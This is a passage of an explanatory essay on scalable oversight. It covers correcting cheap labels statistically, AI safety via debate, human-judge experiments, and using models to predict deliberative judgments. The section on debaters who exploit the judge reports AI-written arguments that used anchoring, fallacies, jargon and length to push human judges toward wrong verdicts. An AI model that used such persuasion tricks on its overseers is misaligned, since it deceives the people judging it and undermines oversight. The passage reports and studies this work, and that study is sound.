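The developer could also have ignored the quick labels and reported the 71%, with a standard error of 2.3 points. So in this example the 10,000 quick labels add almost no precision, because they differ from the considered ones too often. If the two kinds of label differed on only 5% of pairs, the standard error of the corrected score would be about 1.2 points.

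Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a tuned version that adjusts how much weight the cheap labels get. The best weight here is about 0.54. The sample was two points easier for the model than the full set, so the tuned score is 71 − 0.54 × 2 = 69.9%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. That is about as precise as having 110 additional considered labels.

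Tuning matters more when the cheap labels come from an AI. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's labels matched people's preferences 68% of the time. If cheap labels differed from the considered ones on 32% of pairs, the simple correction would have a standard error of up to 2.8 points, which is worse than using the considered labels alone.

Small samples can also give unreliable rankings of models. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) corrected AI judges' scores on tests with known answers, using the true answers for 5% of the items. On one science test, the resulting ranking of models correlated 0.77 with the true ranking, but the uncertainty range was 0.45 to 0.89.

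The developer must choose the 400 pairs at random. If, to save money, they rejudge only the pairs on which quick raters disagreed, the labels will probably change more often than in the full set, making the correction too large. They can sample disputed pairs at a higher rate if they record each pair's chance of selection and weight the results to account for it.

Some of the 20% difference may also come from inconsistency, since people often change their answer when they repeat a comparison under the same conditions. Collecting a second quick label for each of the 400 pairs would help estimate how much.

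The standard error covers only the random variation from sampling pairs. If careful raters also miss an invented sentence, the corrected score includes their mistake and the interval doesn't reflect it. The developer could rejudge some of the 400 pairs under even better conditions and see whether the score changes again. Measuring that change precisely takes many pairs, which quickly gets expensive. With 40 pairs and labels that differ on 10% of them, the standard error of the change is about five points.

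### Debate as a shortcut to reflection

Irving and Askell propose debate as a way to approximate the answer people would give on reflection. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question. A human judge reads the transcript and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The developer trains both systems to win. Irving and Askell hope that when both debate as well as possible, the winning answers are true and useful.

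"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without having thought of passports. If the first debater is good at predicting which arguments would win, and it loses with the one it chose, that is evidence that no other objection would have worked. A short debate can therefore substitute for a much longer process of thought. People can run such a debate, unlike Christiano's construction with an oracle.

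Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. The judge will reward debaters for pointing out a bias if he or she is willing to drop it, but for confirming it if he or she likes to hear it confirmed. The two researchers conjecture that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and makes things worse for those below it, but they call this only an intuition. The range between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, and the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

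They also point out that researchers can test debate only on questions whose answers they already know. The results below therefore come from questions of fact.

### How human judges have done

Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single advisor argues for an answer that is right half the time. Consultancy is a pessimistic model of ordinary rating, where a person sees a chatbot's answer and nobody argues against it.

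The two older studies used the same reading test as Pang and colleagues, but the judges couldn't read the stories. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023) recruited most of their debaters from a university debate team and also tried GPT-4 as a debater. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024) used AI debaters selected for persuasiveness. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) chose 68 judges with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) asked about little-known technologies, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the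 topic.

| Study | Accuracy without help | With one advisor | With debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | About 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (advisor group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (advisor group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

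Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single advisor, except when GPT-4 did the arguing in 2023. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who did better when it argued for the wrong answer than for the right one. Skilled human advisors who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges, who became more accurate as debaters got more persuasive but less accurate as single advisors got more persuasive. This is encouraging for debate because developers expect AI systems to become more persuasive.

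In both reading studies, debaters who had read a story could show verified quotations from it to a judge who had not. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges saw 3.5% of the story on average. The debaters had found the passages that mattered, which Saunders and colleagues' labelers had trouble doing on their own. These two studies are therefore good evidence that debate helps people find relevant information, but weaker evidence that it replaces further thought about information they already have.

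Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and skeptical judges. Relying on a single advisor was riskier. Only 49% of judges who began with the right answer were still right at the end when the advisor argued for the wrong one.

The newest of these experiments gave debaters no hidden text, and its gains are harder to interpret. Among judges who read a debate alone, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). But they started below chance, and the percentages imply that 53 of 92 were right at the end, which coin flips could easily produce. Nobody answered twice without an intervention, so some of the rise may only reflect an unlucky first round. The results look better for groups. Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, and the accuracy of these group decisions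 rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When judges talked to one another after reading the debate, their accuracy didn't improve any further.

A developer could also keep only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. Human judges who read debates, including those who later discussed them, were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Keeping only verdicts above that cutoff discards nearly three quarters of them, probably including those on the hardest pairs. Even judges in the 2023 debates who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

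### Debaters who exploit the judge

A debate can go wrong if one side wins by its manner of arguing. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI-written debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote the arguments of one side, which could be the right or the wrong one, to use one of four tricks: anchoring the judge on early information, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

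The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four seemed to help by 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them. These figures overstate how well a typical trick works, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. More worryingly, the two figures average 52%, so debate left these judges little better than chance at telling a culprit from an innocent suspect.

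Everyone in the study saw a debate, so the study can't show whether a single misleading argument would have fooled people more. It does show that letting an opponent reply isn't enough to cancel a rhetorical trick. Judges who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Asking judges to check such evidence might help, although perhaps those who mentioned it were better judges anyway.

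The researchers could measure the damage because they knew the culprit and had written the tricks themselves. A developer who doesn't know the right answer can still detect some of this damage by swapping the speaking order, or by having another model restate both cases in the same plain style. A verdict that changes when only the style changes is suspect, even on a value question such as whether to tell the frail father about his friend. Restating the cases won't expose a false argument that is still convincing in plain words.

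### Is there a threshold?

Ability clearly matters among human judges. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. But no study has found a level of ability below which debate makes judges less accurate.

AI judges fit the conjecture only roughly. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate lowered the accuracy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48% and raised GPT-5.2's from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at 85% and fell to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer therefore can't tell from a judge's accuracy before debate whether debate will improve it.

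Weak judges may do better when AI advisors collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisors worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest AI judge did 6.3% better than with debate, while two stronger judges did slightly worse. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) favors debate for weak AI judges when the task is to give a reward label to a stronger model's answer. In that setup, the second model critiques the answer and doesn't have to defend a false one, so the format may matter as much as the judge.

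Mathematical guarantees about debate don't establish whether people are good enough judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. These analyses therefore assume the constitution claim and leave out the case where a judge checks a step and gets it wrong. That error is the one that most concerns someone who wants debate to improve on quick labels. To find such errors, the developer needs questions with known answers, or considered labels collected without the debaters' help.

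### Predicting what raters would say

The approach that takes the least human effort is to have a model predict the considered label. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt. People gave the probability that a statement was true, then revised it as they got more time. For estimation problems, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, they had 15 seconds at first and about four minutes in total. For politicians' claims, they had 30 seconds at first, eight minutes in total, and a search engine. The algorithms had to predict each person's final answer.

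| Method | Error on estimation problems | Error on political claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, all slow answers available for training | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, 97% of slow answers hidden | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Predict the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better. Quick answers helped somewhat on the estimation problems and very little on the political claims. Evans and colleagues describe their dataset as seriously flawed, partly because quick and slow answers were too similar and real differences between people were hard to tell from noise.

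In the last row, a system that gave the true answer to every question did worse than one that always answered 50%, because people ended up unsure or mistaken on many questions. The system with the true answers would be ideal for a developer who wants true labels, but it is a bad predictor of the verdict a rater would actually reach. A model with more knowledge won't automatically predict that verdict better.

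Language models have since made it possible to skip the training and ask for the prediction directly. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, checked such predictions against America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. They gave five language models the participants' profiles, including party, age and education, and had them answer the poll's questions before and after reading balanced briefings. On five questions about supporters of the opposing party, average answers on a scale from 0 to 10 changed as follows, with negative numbers generally meaning less hostility:

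| | Change after the briefing |
| --- | --- |
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Predicting no change would have come closer to the real average than any of the models did. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, where it moved in the wrong direction on 12 of the 47.

The models may not have been responding to the arguments. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both shifted by −0.75, more than three times as far as real people had after deliberating about politics. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the real participants also took part in structured discussions, and all five models are older ones. Still, GPT-5.1's answers before the briefing were plausible, so a developer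 who checked only those would have had no warning of the shift.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports similar trouble simulating a 2017 South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors. AI agents built from real respondents' records didn't match the public's opinions even before deliberation, and they gave too little weight to arguments that seemed to come from other participants.

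It may work better to keep real people and shorten the deliberation. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six AI models. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and the rest discussed travel. After conversations averaging ten minutes, the policy group's opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, while the travel group showed no such pattern.

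The match was only partial. The deliberative polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations left it about the same (+0.03). A short chat may give people much of the information they would get in a deliberative poll, but not the effect of meeting someone who disagrees. A developer who looked only at average opinions would miss this difference.

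In all of these tests, researchers found the errors by comparing predictions or shortcuts with answers people had given after deliberating. A developer can build the same check into the scoring by replacing the quick labels in the sample correction with predicted considered labels. If the predictions agree with 90% of the considered labels on the 400 pairs, the standard error falls from 2.2 points to about 1.6. If the predictions are useless, the tuned version of the correction gives them almost no weight, and the score depends almost entirely on the 400 considered labels. Bad predictions make the score less precise but don't bias it, provided that nobody used those 400 labels to train the predictor.

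Researchers can test a prediction of what raters would conclude after an hour with the sources by having raters spend the hour and collecting their labels, but they can't collect labels to test a prediction of what raters would conclude after a thousand years of thought.
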